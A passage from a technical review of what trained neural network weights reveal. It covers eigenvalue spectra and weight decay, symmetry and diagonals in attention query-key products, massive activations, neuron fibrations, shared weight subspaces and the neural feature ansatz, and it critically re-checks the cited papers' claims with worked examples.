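and the solution is s = t − μ, or zero if t is smaller than μ. With μ = 0.5, preferred strengths of 3, 1 and 0.2 become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two. If there were a single layer, the penalty would be (μ/2)s², and the three strengths would become 2, 0.67 and 0.13, with no loss of rank. Weight decay thus removes weak directions entirely when the network is built from products of matrices, as the query and key matrices of a transformer are. When Martin and Mahoney applied an extreme penalty to their small AlexNet, they produced the last of their phases, in which almost all the rank disappears. A few dominant eigenvalues can therefore be a sign of too much weight decay.

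### Tests on current models

Wilson and colleagues, including Mahoney, ran the most recent test of these predictions. They first repeated the old comparison on the original ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights. Then they computed the same measures for the weights that the software library torchvision distributed in May 2026, which cover more model families. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with accuracy across all the models in each set. Under the theory behind each measure, this correlation should be negative.

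| Measure | Original weights | Weights of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Weighted alpha (α̂) | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| Sum of squared weights | −0.88 | 0.54 |
| Free energy of the last layer | 0.48 | −0.71 |

Weighted alpha predicted accuracy well for the original weights, but its correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign for the current ones. Among ResNets alone, a different way of training was enough to weaken the correlation from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the current weights may be over-regularised because developers have tuned their training so carefully.

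Wilson and colleagues derive their own measure, the free energy, from a Bayesian analysis of the last layer. When its one adjustable number is set to the best value, the free energy depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 1, while 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 3 give about 2.1. At this setting, equal eigenvalues give a lower free energy than heavy-tailed ones, which should mean a better model. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that heavier tails are better, even though Wilson and colleagues present their work as an explanation of it.

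The free energy does not work for vision transformers or for networks with dropout just before the last layer, and the set of current models leaves these out. It also failed for VGG in the original set. It followed the test error closely during the training of image classifiers, but only after Wilson and colleagues had used test data to find the moment of lowest test error and set the adjustable number from it.

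For language models, the correlations with benchmark accuracy were −0.66 across six sizes of Pythia and −0.77 across six sizes of Qwen3.5. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would be correlated at least this strongly, in either direction, about 18 per cent of the time for the Pythia value and 10 per cent for the Qwen3.5 value. Larger models in a family also usually perform better, so the measure should be judged by whether it predicts accuracy better than the number of parameters does. During the training of single Pythia models, the correlations with test error were above 0.96, but any quantity that changes steadily during training would also correlate strongly with test error. In most layers of the largest Pythia model, the correlation for the query and key matrices was strong but in the opposite direction to the one expected.

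Some researchers already rely on the theory. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* uses α to judge how well each layer of a language model is trained, and *HTMuon* (2026) modifies an optimiser to encourage heavier tails. Such a modification changes every update, so even if it helps, the heavier tails may not be the reason.

### What the eigenvalues leave out

Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change its spectrum, but rescaling them does. In a random layer with 1,000 ReLU neurons and 500 inputs, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 3 creates an eigenvalue of at least 9 · 500/1,000 = 4.5, well outside the random range, and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 keeps the network's function the same. Rescaling can therefore give an untrained network outliers, or even a heavy tail. Martin and colleagues call α scale-invariant, but this only means that α stays the same when the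 whole matrix is multiplied by one number. The spectra of ReLU networks should therefore be compared after balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

Heavy-tailed spectra can also form when a network only memorises its training data. Wilson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly permuted labels, so that the images contained no information about the labels. The same family of heavy-tailed curves still fitted the spectrum very well, so a heavy tail is not evidence that a network found a rule.

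Most importantly, the spectrum contains no information about directions. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first input, and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) triples the second, but both have singular values 3 and 1. If the first input indicated fur and the second feathers, the two layers would emphasise different features despite having identical spectra. Replacing the singular vectors in every layer of a good network with random orthonormal ones would leave all the eigenvalues, α, α̂ and the free energy unchanged, but the network would almost certainly do no better than guessing.

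Any link between spectra and accuracy must therefore come from how networks are normally trained, so it can fail when training methods change. Comparing a layer's spectrum with that of a random matrix of the same shape can show that training has altered the layer and which singular values to examine. Finding out which features the layer responds to requires the singular vectors and, beyond the first layer, real activations, as in the overlaps that Staats and colleagues measured.

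## Symmetric, directional and diagonal patterns in transformer weights

A matrix's eigenvalues don't show which coordinates it connects. We can measure some of this in a transformer's attention layers, because the query and key matrices combine into a square matrix whose rows and columns refer to the same coordinates. This matrix is fairly symmetric in some models, has a few dominant columns in others, and has a strong diagonal in many layers of vision transformers. Building symmetry or a diagonal into an untrained network often improves training.

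### The query-key product

A transformer represents each token by a list of coordinates x. How much token i draws on token j depends on the score

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_q W_kᵀ xⱼ

where W_q is the query matrix and W_k the key matrix. The softmax function then turns token i's scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1.

Only the product M = W_qW_kᵀ affects the scores, so very different pairs of query and key matrices can produce the same scores. For example, the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) is the product when W_q = M and W_k is the identity matrix, and also when W_q is the identity and W_k = Mᵀ. The query matrix alone would show all of M's structure in the first case and none of it in the second.

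The entries of M are easier to interpret. For tokens a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the score of a for b is the top right entry, 1, and the score of b for a is the bottom left entry, 0. If M were symmetric, the two scores would be equal.

### Scores for symmetry and direction

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, compared models trained to fill in masked tokens, such as BERT, with models trained to predict the next token, such as GPT. They split M into a symmetric part S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and a skew-symmetric part N = (M − Mᵀ)/2. The symmetry score is

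s = (‖S‖² − ‖N‖²) / ‖M‖² = trace(MM) / ‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A symmetric matrix scores 1 and a skew-symmetric one −1. In the example, ‖S‖² is 5.5, ‖N‖² is 0.5 and ‖M‖² is 6, so s = 5/6. The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 2, which would give 5/3. That is outside the range of −1 to 1 that the paper itself states, so the factor is probably a slip. The reported scores are all below 0.8 and do not settle which version produced them.

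The directionality score compares unusually large rows with unusually large columns. Saponati and colleagues add up the lengths of all rows that exceed the average row length by a set number of standard deviations, do the same for columns, and compute

d = (rows − columns) / (rows + columns)

If the outlying rows total 10 and the outlying columns 30, d is −0.5. A large column means attention scores depend heavily on one coordinate of the token receiving attention. Both measures are close to zero for products of untrained query and key matrices.

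These scores depend on the scale of individual coordinates, but not on their order or on how M is split into two matrices. Many transformers normalise each layer's input and then multiply every coordinate by a trained gain. Doubling a coordinate's gain and halving its weights in the query, key and value matrices leaves the network's function unchanged, but shrinks that coordinate's row and column in M. Multiplying the gains into the weights before measuring would remove this ambiguity.

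Each layer also has several attention heads, each with its own product, and Saponati and colleagues add these products together. The sum can be symmetric even when the individual products are not. For example, if one head's product has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and another's has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), each product has a symmetry score of 0, but their sum has a score of 1. Scoring each head separately would show whether this happens in practice.

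### What trained models look like

The table gives the scores for some of the language models surveyed. Each model's score is the median over its layers.

| Models | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, six sizes | Masked tokens | 0.44 to 0.77 | −0.79 to −0.03 |
| RoBERTa and XLM-R | Masked tokens | 0.47 to 0.51 | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| ModernBERT-base | Masked tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
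| GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL | Next token | 0.12 to 0.15 | −0.58 to −0.23 |
| Llama 2 | Next token | 0.02 to 0.17 | −0.29 to −0.15 |
| Llama 3 to 3.2 | Next token | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.77 to 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | Next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Masked-token models are clearly more symmetric, with the main exception of ModernBERT, which scores about the same as GPT-2 medium (0.17). Directionality separates the groups less well. BERT-tiny, a masked-token model, has the strongest column dominance in the survey, and two entries for Llama 3 8B have scores of −0.65 and 0.01.

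The architecture may explain part of the difference in symmetry. Llama 3, Mistral-7B and the largest Llama 2 share each set of keys among several query heads, and all have symmetry scores of 0.03 or less. The smaller Llama 2 models do not share keys and score 0.12 and 0.17. Llama, Mistral and ModernBERT also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the text, so M alone doesn't determine the attention score between tokens at different positions.

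Saponati and colleagues therefore have better evidence from models they trained themselves. On each of three text collections, they trained one version of a 12-layer BERT architecture to fill in masked tokens and another to predict the next token. The masked-token versions became more symmetric on all three, especially in their later layers, and the next-token versions had more dominant columns. The two versions differed only in the task and in the rule that next-token models cannot attend to later tokens. This is strong evidence that the task affects the product, but it does not show which facts about the text, if any, the product encodes.

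### Why the task would affect symmetry

The explanation starts from the gradient. If M were trained directly, and leaving out the softmax, one step would add a sum over pairs of tokens:

ΔM ∝ Σ βᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼᵀ

Here i is the token to predict, j is a token in its context, and βᵢⱼ measures how much the error would fall if i attended more to j. Each term is a rank-1 matrix.

Suppose xᵢ = (1, 2), xⱼ = (1, 0) and β = 1. The term xᵢxⱼᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and its symmetry score is 0.2. In next-token training, the earlier token helps predict the later one but never the reverse, so this is the pair's only term. If both tokens can help predict each other, the pair also contributes βⱼᵢxⱼxᵢᵀ. With equal β's, the two terms add up to a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 0), which is symmetric.

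The argument holds only if βᵢⱼ and βⱼᵢ are similar, which Saponati and colleagues assume rather than derive. It also applies only partly to a single training step. A term has a mirror-image partner in the same step only if both tokens are masked, so with 15 per cent of the tokens masked, only about 15 per cent of the terms have one. Over many steps, though, the same pairs of words occur in both roles.

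Their argument for dominant columns is less convincing. The squared lengths of the rows add up to the same total as those of the columns, since both totals count every entry once. Columns can therefore dominate only by being more unequal than rows. The proof assumes that the coordinates of a context token all have the same variance, while those of predicted tokens have different variances. If the variances are 1 and 1 for the context token and 3 and 1 for a predicted token, both columns of the expected update have squared length 4, while the rows have 6 and 2, so the largest of the four is a row. The proof compares the columns only with rows of below-average variance, which in this example is the row with squared length 2.

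If we exchange the variances, so that the context token has the unequal coordinates, the columns have 6 and 2 and the largest value is in a column. Language models have a token like this, described in the last part of this section.

### Starting from symmetric weights

Saponati and colleagues also imposed symmetry before training. They drew W_q at random and set W_k = W_q, which gives M a symmetry score of 1. They then trained the models to fill in masked tokens. The last column shows how much sooner the symmetrically initialized model reached the ordinary model's final loss, as a share of the training run.

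| Layers | Training text | Final loss, ordinary start | Final loss, symmetric start | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jigsaw | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
| 4 | Wikipedia | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| 4 | Red Pajama | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| 12 | Jigsaw | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| 12 | Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| 12 | Red Pajama | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

Symmetric initialization helped in five of the six cases. The summary page for *The underlying structures of self-attention* adds a 24-layer model trained on Red Pajama, for which it lowered the loss from 0.209 to 0.189. The page gives the time saved as 34 per cent in its table and 44 per cent in its text.

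However, besides making M symmetric, setting W_k = W_q ensures that a token's score for itself is never negative, because the score becomes xᵀW_qW_qᵀx, the squared length of W_qᵀx. M also gets a positive diagonal, so tokens start by attending to themselves and to similar tokens. This, rather than symmetry, could be the cause of the improvement. To separate the two effects, one could multiply each column of W_q by a random sign before copying it into W_k. M would still be symmetric, but its diagonal entries would average about zero.

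### Diagonals in vision transformers

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. After training on ImageNet, many of its heads had a query-key product with a clearly positive diagonal, most prominently in the early layers. The negative diagonal appeared in the product of the value matrix, which determines what information a token passes on, and the projection matrix, which maps the result back to the original coordinates. Saponati and colleagues mistakenly describe the query-key diagonal as negative.

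In GPT-2 the pattern was less clear, and both diagonals often had the opposite signs. It was also much weaker in a vision transformer trained only on CIFAR-10. This may be because the images are less varied, or because training on CIFAR-10 involves far fewer steps.

Trockman and Kolter then wrote the pattern into untrained networks:

W_qW_kᵀ ≈ 0.7Z + 0.7I and W_vW_proj ≈ 0.4Z′ − 0.4I

I is the identity matrix, and Z and Z′ are random noise. They used singular values to split each product back into two matrices. They also gave each patch a position code made of sine waves, so that nearby patches have similar codes. When the product is close to the identity, the score of two patches includes the inner product of their position codes, so each patch starts by attending mostly to itself and its neighbours. Before any training, the resulting attention maps looked somewhat like those of the network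 trained on ImageNet, particularly in the early layers. So here a pattern in the weights does predict something about the network's behaviour on real images.

The accuracies below are for the small vision transformer. The two ImageNet rows use different training recipes.

| Data set | Ordinary start | Diagonal start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.1% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45.2% | 50.9% |
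| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet, 150 passes | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet, 300 passes | 72.1% | 72.7% |

The gain almost disappears with the longer ImageNet training recipe, which researchers developed for vision transformers. Better training can evidently provide most of the benefit of the diagonal initialization.

Ablations on CIFAR-10 show that the parts of the method depend on each other. The full method reached 91.4 per cent accuracy in this comparison. Accuracy was 89.2 per cent with only the query-key diagonal and 87.2 per cent with only the value-projection diagonal, the latter about the same as with the position codes alone. Making the value-projection diagonal positive instead of negative reduced accuracy to 89.7 per cent. Trockman and Kolter suggest that a negative diagonal lets a patch subtract its surroundings, much as an edge detector does.

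### Useful without being learned

Trockman and Kolter copied the attention weights and position codes from the trained ImageNet network into a new network, which they then trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 91.2 per cent accuracy, no better than the 91.4 per cent from the formula. A short formula therefore seems able to replace most of what the learned attention weights contributed as a starting point.

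The learned weights may still contain more than the formula captures. Some details of the attention weights may be useful only in combination with the layers they trained with, and the rest of the new network was random. The formula also depends partly on data, because Trockman and Kolter took the signs from a trained network and tuned the four numbers on CIFAR-10. But it contains no information about any particular object or class. At most it encodes that neighbouring parts of an image tend to be related, as the idealised filters do in convolutional networks.

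The language results show even more clearly that a pattern can improve training without resembling trained weights. On three language tasks, Trockman and Kolter initialized the query-key product with a positive diagonal, although GPT-2's is often negative, and it still helped a little. On WikiText-103, for example, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 28.87 to 28.21. Such a pattern may simply make the first steps of training easier. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) extends the approach to a transformer's fully connected layers.

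### A few coordinates with huge activations

Other transformer patterns are not useful to copy because their location is arbitrary. In language models, a few coordinates have activations hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single token position, usually the first, almost regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and the surplus weight goes to this token, called the attention sink.

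Each layer writes to a coordinate through particular rows of its output matrices, so the weights behind an unusually large coordinate are those rows across many layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, a preprint by McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), tracks these weights through training.

The outsized coordinates differ from seed to seed. The three largest in Pythia-410m were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in a third. No coordinate appears twice, as one would expect if they were drawn at random from 1,024. Permutation symmetry applies to a transformer's coordinates too, so a coordinate's index has no meaning outside its own run.

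Which coordinates become largest is settled early in training. In the default run of Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a model with 51 million parameters, the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 to 207 and stayed there from about step 5,000 of 40,000. The top three were also the same for ten unrelated passages of text, so their identity carries no information about the input.

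The three coordinates still affect attention to the sink. At step 16,000 of the Pythia run, removing any one of them reduced this attention by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08. Testing them only one at a time would have made them look nearly irrelevant. Removing random coordinates had almost no effect.

### How weight decay limits their size

Weight decay lowers the rank of the query-key product and also strongly affects the size of these activations. McClendon and colleagues continued training the 51-million-parameter model from near the point where its activations peaked. The median activation at the sink kept rising without weight decay, but with it the median fell by 11 per cent when the learning rate was constant and by 18 per cent when it decreased as usual. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off at a constant learning rate.

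In separate runs with different amounts of weight decay λ, the peak came earlier when λ was larger, and its height was roughly proportional to 1/√λ. Quadrupling the weight decay therefore halved the peak. With no weight decay, there was no peak during the run. A simple balance explains the square root. If training pushes the weights up at a rate c/m, where m is their size, and weight decay pulls them down at a rate λm, growth stops when

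c/m = λm, or m = √(c/λ)

McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m because it fits the measured peaks, so the fit alone doesn't confirm it. But the same form also implies that m grows with the square root of time while weight decay is still negligible, and they observed this growth before the peak.

The push also depends on the optimiser. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients were about 100 times too weak to stop weight decay from shrinking the outsized coordinates, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled each weight's step. Some large coordinates survive while others collapse, even though both groups receive similar pushes, and nobody has yet explained why.

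After the peak, with λ = 0.1, the largest activation shrank by about 19 per cent even though the size of the weights behind it grew by 6 per cent, from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues do not know why. Anyone who followed only these weights would have concluded that the activation was still growing.

The outsized coordinates may also explain the dominant columns that Saponati and colleagues found. The first token is part of the context of every later token, and a few of its coordinates are far larger than the rest. Each update to column k of M is proportional to coordinate k of the context token, according to the gradient formula, so these coordinates should have the largest columns. Neither paper tests this. Testing it would require multiplying in the normalisation gains, which are smaller for the outsized coordinates, and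 then checking whether the largest columns belong to those coordinates and still do when a different seed changes which coordinates are outsized.

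## Interchangeable neurons within a network and weight subspaces shared between networks

Researchers have recently reported two kinds of repetition in trained weights. Within one network, several neurons may receive such similar input that a single neuron could replace them. Across networks of the same architecture, the weights may vary along the same few directions. Both patterns could reflect what the networks learned. But a network can also contain near-copies because it has more neurons than it needs, and networks can resemble each other because they started from the same weights.

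### Neurons that receive the same input

Graph theory describes the first kind of repetition as a fibration. It sorts the neurons into groups so that all members of a group receive the same total weight from every group. For two neurons x and y in one group, this means that

W(C, x) = W(C, y) for every group C

where W(C, x) is the sum of the weights from the neurons in C to x. Each input coordinate forms a group of its own, and the biases must match too.

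Suppose hidden neurons A and B both have incoming weights (1, 2), and C has (3, −1). In the next layer, D has weights 2, 3 and 1 from A, B and C, and E has weights 4, 1 and 1. The weights of D and E differ, but for both neurons the weights from the group {A, B} add up to 5 and the weight from C is 1. For the input (1, 1), A and B output 3, C outputs 2, and D and E both output 17. If D and E have outgoing weights 2 and −1, the network's output is 2·17 − 17 = 17.

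Merging a group of neurons keeps the incoming totals they share and adds up their outgoing weights. Merging A with B and D with E reduces the five hidden neurons to three. The merged DE neuron has incoming weights 5 and 1 and outgoing weight 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is still 17. Merging preserves the output for every input because neurons in the same group always have equal activations. Only some networks contain neurons that can be merged this way, although all networks have permutation symmetry.

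A covering is a stricter symmetry in which the outgoing connections must match as well.

### How far trained networks shrink

According to a post on the Russian website MirTesen, the September 2026 preprint *Emergence of fibrations, compression, and symmetry breaking in artificial neural networks* by Velarde, Parra, Hashemi and Makse reports that training deep networks produces fibrations and coverings. The preprint also proposes compressing networks with a rule based on the mean weights of the neurons in a group.

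In *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs*, Boldi, Velarde and Makse (2026) measure how far merging neurons can shrink a trained network. Trained weights can't be expected to match exactly, so their method allows a tolerance ε. Each neuron has a list of the totals it receives from each group, and the distance between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Neurons may share a group if all their lists lie within ε of a common centre. If D received 5 and 1, and E received 5.2 and 0.9, the centre could be 5.1 and 0.95, and ε = 0.15 would let them merge. In practice, Boldi and colleagues first divide the distances in each layer by the median distance between its neurons.

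They applied this rule to three networks after training. In the two convolutional ones, the units are feature maps.

| Network and data | ε | Units kept | Parameters kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0 | 100% | 100% | 97.76% |
| | 0.4 | 76% | 79% | 97.53% |
| | 0.5 | 42% | 45% | 79.6% |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.09% |
| | 0.4 | 94% | 93% | 98.89% |
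| | 0.5 | 10% | 2.6% | 14.7% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 94.16% |
| | 0.30 | 69% | 55% | 91.53% |
| | 0.35 | 62% | 44% | 90.18% |
| | 0.40 | 48% | 28% | 10.0% |

None of the networks lost any units at ε = 0, so the symmetry is only approximate. VGG16 had the largest reduction that kept accuracy above 90 per cent, to 44 per cent of its parameters. Boldi and colleagues attribute the sudden drops in accuracy to their worst-case criterion, and note that accuracy declines more gradually with less strict grouping methods.

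The choice of scale also helps explain the losses. Two neurons in a group can each be ε from the centre, and so 2ε apart. At ε = 0.5, 2ε is the median distance between neurons in the layer, so the rule can merge neurons that are no more alike than a typical pair.

### Redundancy without learned symmetry

Boldi and colleagues did not test an untrained network, but we can estimate the result. Each neuron in the first hidden layer of their fully connected network has 784 incoming weights. If these were independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance, the distances between neurons would typically differ from the median by only about 3 per cent. Two neurons can merge at ε = 0.4 only if the distance between them is at most 0.8 times the median, so almost no pair would merge. The removal of 24 per cent of the units is therefore probably an effect of training.

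The merging need not result from what the network learned from the data. With weight decay, the incoming weights of dead neurons shrink towards zero, so these neurons become nearly identical and the rule can merge them without reducing accuracy. The reported totals imply that the fully connected network kept about 249 of its 300 neurons in the first hidden layer and 56 of its 100 in the second. Removing the dead neurons first would show how many useful neurons are near-copies of each other.

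Very wide networks can be redundant even without training. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) treats a layer's neurons as a collection whose order does not matter. According to the research institute IAIFI, neurons packed into a bounded region must eventually form clusters, and a few weighted representatives can replace each cluster. For example, if each neuron has two incoming weights between −1 and 1, we can divide the possible weights into 100 squares, and some square must contain at least ten of any 1,000 neurons. With 784 incoming weights, even dividing each range in half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, so crowding alone cannot explain near-copies among a few hundred neurons.

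The fibration criterion also depends on the scale of the weights. It treats two bias-free ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 2) and (2, 4) as different, even though their activations are always proportional and one neuron could replace both. Scaling every neuron's incoming weights to the same length before comparing them, and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, would fix this.

Proportional neurons are plausible because Kumar and Haupt found that very small initial weights turn towards directions that depend on the inputs and the correct answers. If neurons become proportional this way, their directions would reflect the data, but the number of neurons sharing each direction might depend mainly on the layer's width. One could test this by doubling the width and checking whether training produces more groups of proportional neurons or just larger groups.

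### Recurring wiring patterns

An earlier study varied both the data and the initial weights, which is what the work on fibrations still needs. Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for motifs, which are small wiring patterns that occur more often than in randomised versions of the same network. They scored each motif by

Z = (number in the network − average number in the randomised networks) / standard deviation

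A motif that occurs 130 times, against 100 ± 10 in the randomised networks, has Z = 3.

Their network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU neurons, and 4 outputs. They trained it on two synthetic data sets with four classes each. In one, the values spread down a branching tree, so the inputs had a hierarchical structure. In the other, each class used a separate group of inputs, and all examples of a class were identical.

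The same two four-neuron motifs stood out with all three initialisation methods. This consistency may come from the layered design rather than learning. If the randomised networks do not preserve the layers, patterns typical of any layered network will score highly. Zambra and colleagues found six-neuron motifs more informative about the effect of the data, but harder to interpret.

Zambra and colleagues conclude that learning mainly shapes the final wiring but that initialisation can strongly bias it. Two initialisation methods, orthogonal and Xavier, gave the untrained network more pronounced motifs and also led to faster learning. They suggest that the initial motifs might help the network learn. However, researchers designed both methods to keep training efficient in deep networks, which could explain the faster learning even if the motifs play no part. Since motifs are present before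 training and depend on how the weights were drawn, a high motif score in a trained network is evidence of learning only if it differs from the same network's score before training.

### A few directions for many models

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim that networks with the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their initial weights and training data. A low-dimensional subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions.

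In the simplest version of their method, they take one layer's weight matrix W from every model, subtract an average μ, and place the results side by side. A singular value decomposition of this wide matrix then gives a list of directions, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Keeping the first few as the columns of a matrix U gives the approximation

W ≈ μ + UUᵀ(W − μ)

All models share μ and U, and each model has its own coefficients, Uᵀ(W − μ). Suppose one model's W − μ has columns (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another's has columns (2, 2) and (−2, −2). All four columns are multiples of (1, 1), so a single direction is enough to reproduce both matrices exactly. The method can also find shared directions for the rows.

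The analysis covers more than 1,200 models, most of them downloaded from public collections.

| Models | Number | How they were trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | Fine-tuned from one language model |
| Vision transformers | About 500 | Public models with varied data and training methods |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Public models |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 | Fine-tuned |
| StyleGAN2 (image generation) | 20 | Different image collections |
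| 3D-shape models | 20 | From scratch, one shape each |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | From scratch on different data sets |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | Language tasks from the GLUE benchmark |

The adapters use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to them. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variation among the 500 Mistral adapters. Adapters reconstructed from the main directions worked well, even on tasks that were not used to find those directions, while adapters reconstructed from the remaining directions did much worse. This difference is good evidence that the main directions matter for the fine-tuned behaviour.

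Vision transformers reconstructed from 16 directions reached 94.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.4 for the originals. For five models outside the collection, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent. For the nine ResNets, which matter more for the claim of universality, it fell from 81.0 to 77.9 per cent.

Kaushik and colleagues also used the directions to learn new tasks. They froze the directions of a vision transformer and trained only about 10,000 coefficients, instead of all 86 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 90.1 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent for full training. The gap was larger on a data set of flowers, where accuracy was 90.1 per cent, compared with 98.8 per cent for full training. On six language tasks, training coefficients for RoBERTa gave an average score of 84.0, compared with 83.7 for ordinary LoRA.

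### The common parent

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network start with identical weights. If fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly, the models' weights will remain similar whatever the models learn. The Mistral adapters and the Llama models have shared starting points of this kind, and many of the public vision transformers probably do too.

Subtracting the average does not solve the problem. When the method decomposes only one side of the matrix, μ contains one number per row, so most of the parent remains in the weights. Suppose the parent's matrix has rows (3, −3) and (0, 0). Fine-tuning changes the second row to (0.1, −0.1) in one model and (−0.1, 0.1) in another. All the row averages are zero, so subtracting them changes nothing, and the direction (1, 0) explains 99.9 per cent of the variation. But this direction describes only the parent, so reconstructing the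 two models from it removes everything fine-tuning added.

When the method decomposes both sides, μ is the average of all the models, which is usually close to the parent. The reconstruction adds μ back, so a model could still perform well even if the shared directions contributed nothing. The missing baseline is μ alone, with each model's own first and last layers left in place. Kaushik and colleagues excluded those layers when they decomposed the vision transformers. For the new tasks, the baseline should train the same number of coefficients on random directions.

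Adapters avoid part of this problem because they contain only the changes to the parent's weights, but the parent also influences those changes. Kaushik and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output depends on them almost linearly. Gradient descent without weight decay can then move the weights only along combinations of the gradients of the parent's output. If a few directions dominate those gradients for most inputs, different tasks will change the weights along similar directions. These directions would reflect the parent's architecture and earlier training, and the coefficients would contain the information about each new task.

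The adapters may also share a random initialisation. LoRA usually sets one of its two small matrices to random values and the other to zero. If the creators of a collection used the same seed every time, every adapter would start with the same random matrix, and so with some of the same directions.

### Models trained independently

Collections trained from scratch avoid the problem of a common parent if each model also had its own seed. But their weights are then harder to compare, because neuron 7 in one network has no special relation to neuron 7 in another. For example, suppose two identical networks each have a layer whose matrix has columns (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The single direction (1, 0) describes the columns in both networks. If we swap the layer's two neurons in the second network and adjust the next layer to match, the columns there become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second network still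 computes the same function, but we now need two directions to describe the columns of both networks.

Kaushik and colleagues' algorithm takes "aligned" weights. Models fine-tuned from one parent are already aligned, but independently trained models need their neurons matched first. Skipping this step would normally make a shared subspace harder to find, so a lack of alignment cannot by itself explain why the nine ResNets were reconstructed well.

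If a shared subspace keeps most of the directions, a network may stay accurate after projection even if it has nothing in common with the others. For example, a random subspace with 230 of 256 directions preserves about 90 per cent of the variation in any unrelated matrix. Studies that report the accuracy therefore also need to report the number of directions kept and the result for a random subspace of the same size.

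Kaushik and colleagues also score how suitable each collection is for estimating a subspace, using the number of models and the heavy-tail exponent α of their spectra. The scores are low for the ResNets (0.02), the StyleGAN2 models (0.06) and the 3D-shape models (0.15). By this measure, some of the collections best suited to ruling out common ancestry give the least reliable estimates. They acknowledge that their theory does not prove universality and that several collections fall outside its assumptions. The theorem gives conditions for estimating a shared subspace from enough models, but it does not establish that a small one exists.

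Randomly reordering the neurons in every model before the decomposition, and adjusting the neighbouring layers to preserve each model's function, would help to identify the source of the similarity. This should destroy most of the shared directions among neurons in models with a common parent. It should make little difference to independently trained models that were never aligned, because their neuron order is already arbitrary. Any similarity that remains must come from something other than matching neurons, such as positions within a filter, which have the same order in every network.

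## Recovering what a network learned from its weights alone

Networks can have similar weights because they share a parent network, so the similarity may reveal little about what any of them learned. A more direct test is to take a single network's weights, without seeing its training data, and try to work out which features the network responds to, which data shaped it, or how it behaves. Researchers first attempted this with formulas and with classifiers trained on thousands of networks. In November 2026, a group at MIT reported that a large language model could do this by reading the weights as text.

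### A formula for what a layer responds to

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a formula that links a layer's weights to the inputs that matter to the network. A revised version appeared in *Science* in 2024. They call it the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being a form that one assumes and then tests. For a layer with weight matrix W and input h, it states that after training

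WᵀW ∝ (average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ)^α

The gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the network's output changes with each coordinate of h. Multiplying every pair of its entries gives a square table, and averaging these tables over the training examples gives the average gradient outer product. The 2022 preprint sets the power α to 1, but later papers allow other values.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² does not depend on x₂, so its gradient is (2x₁, 0). Over three training examples with x₁ equal to −1, 1 and 2, the average of 4x₁² is 8, and the averaged table has rows (8, 0) and (0, 0). In WᵀW, the diagonal entry for an input is the sum of the squared weights leaving that input, so the ansatz predicts that every weight leaving x₂ is zero. If the function depended only on x₁ + x₂, all four entries of the table would be equal, and the ansatz would require every neuron to give both inputs the same weight.

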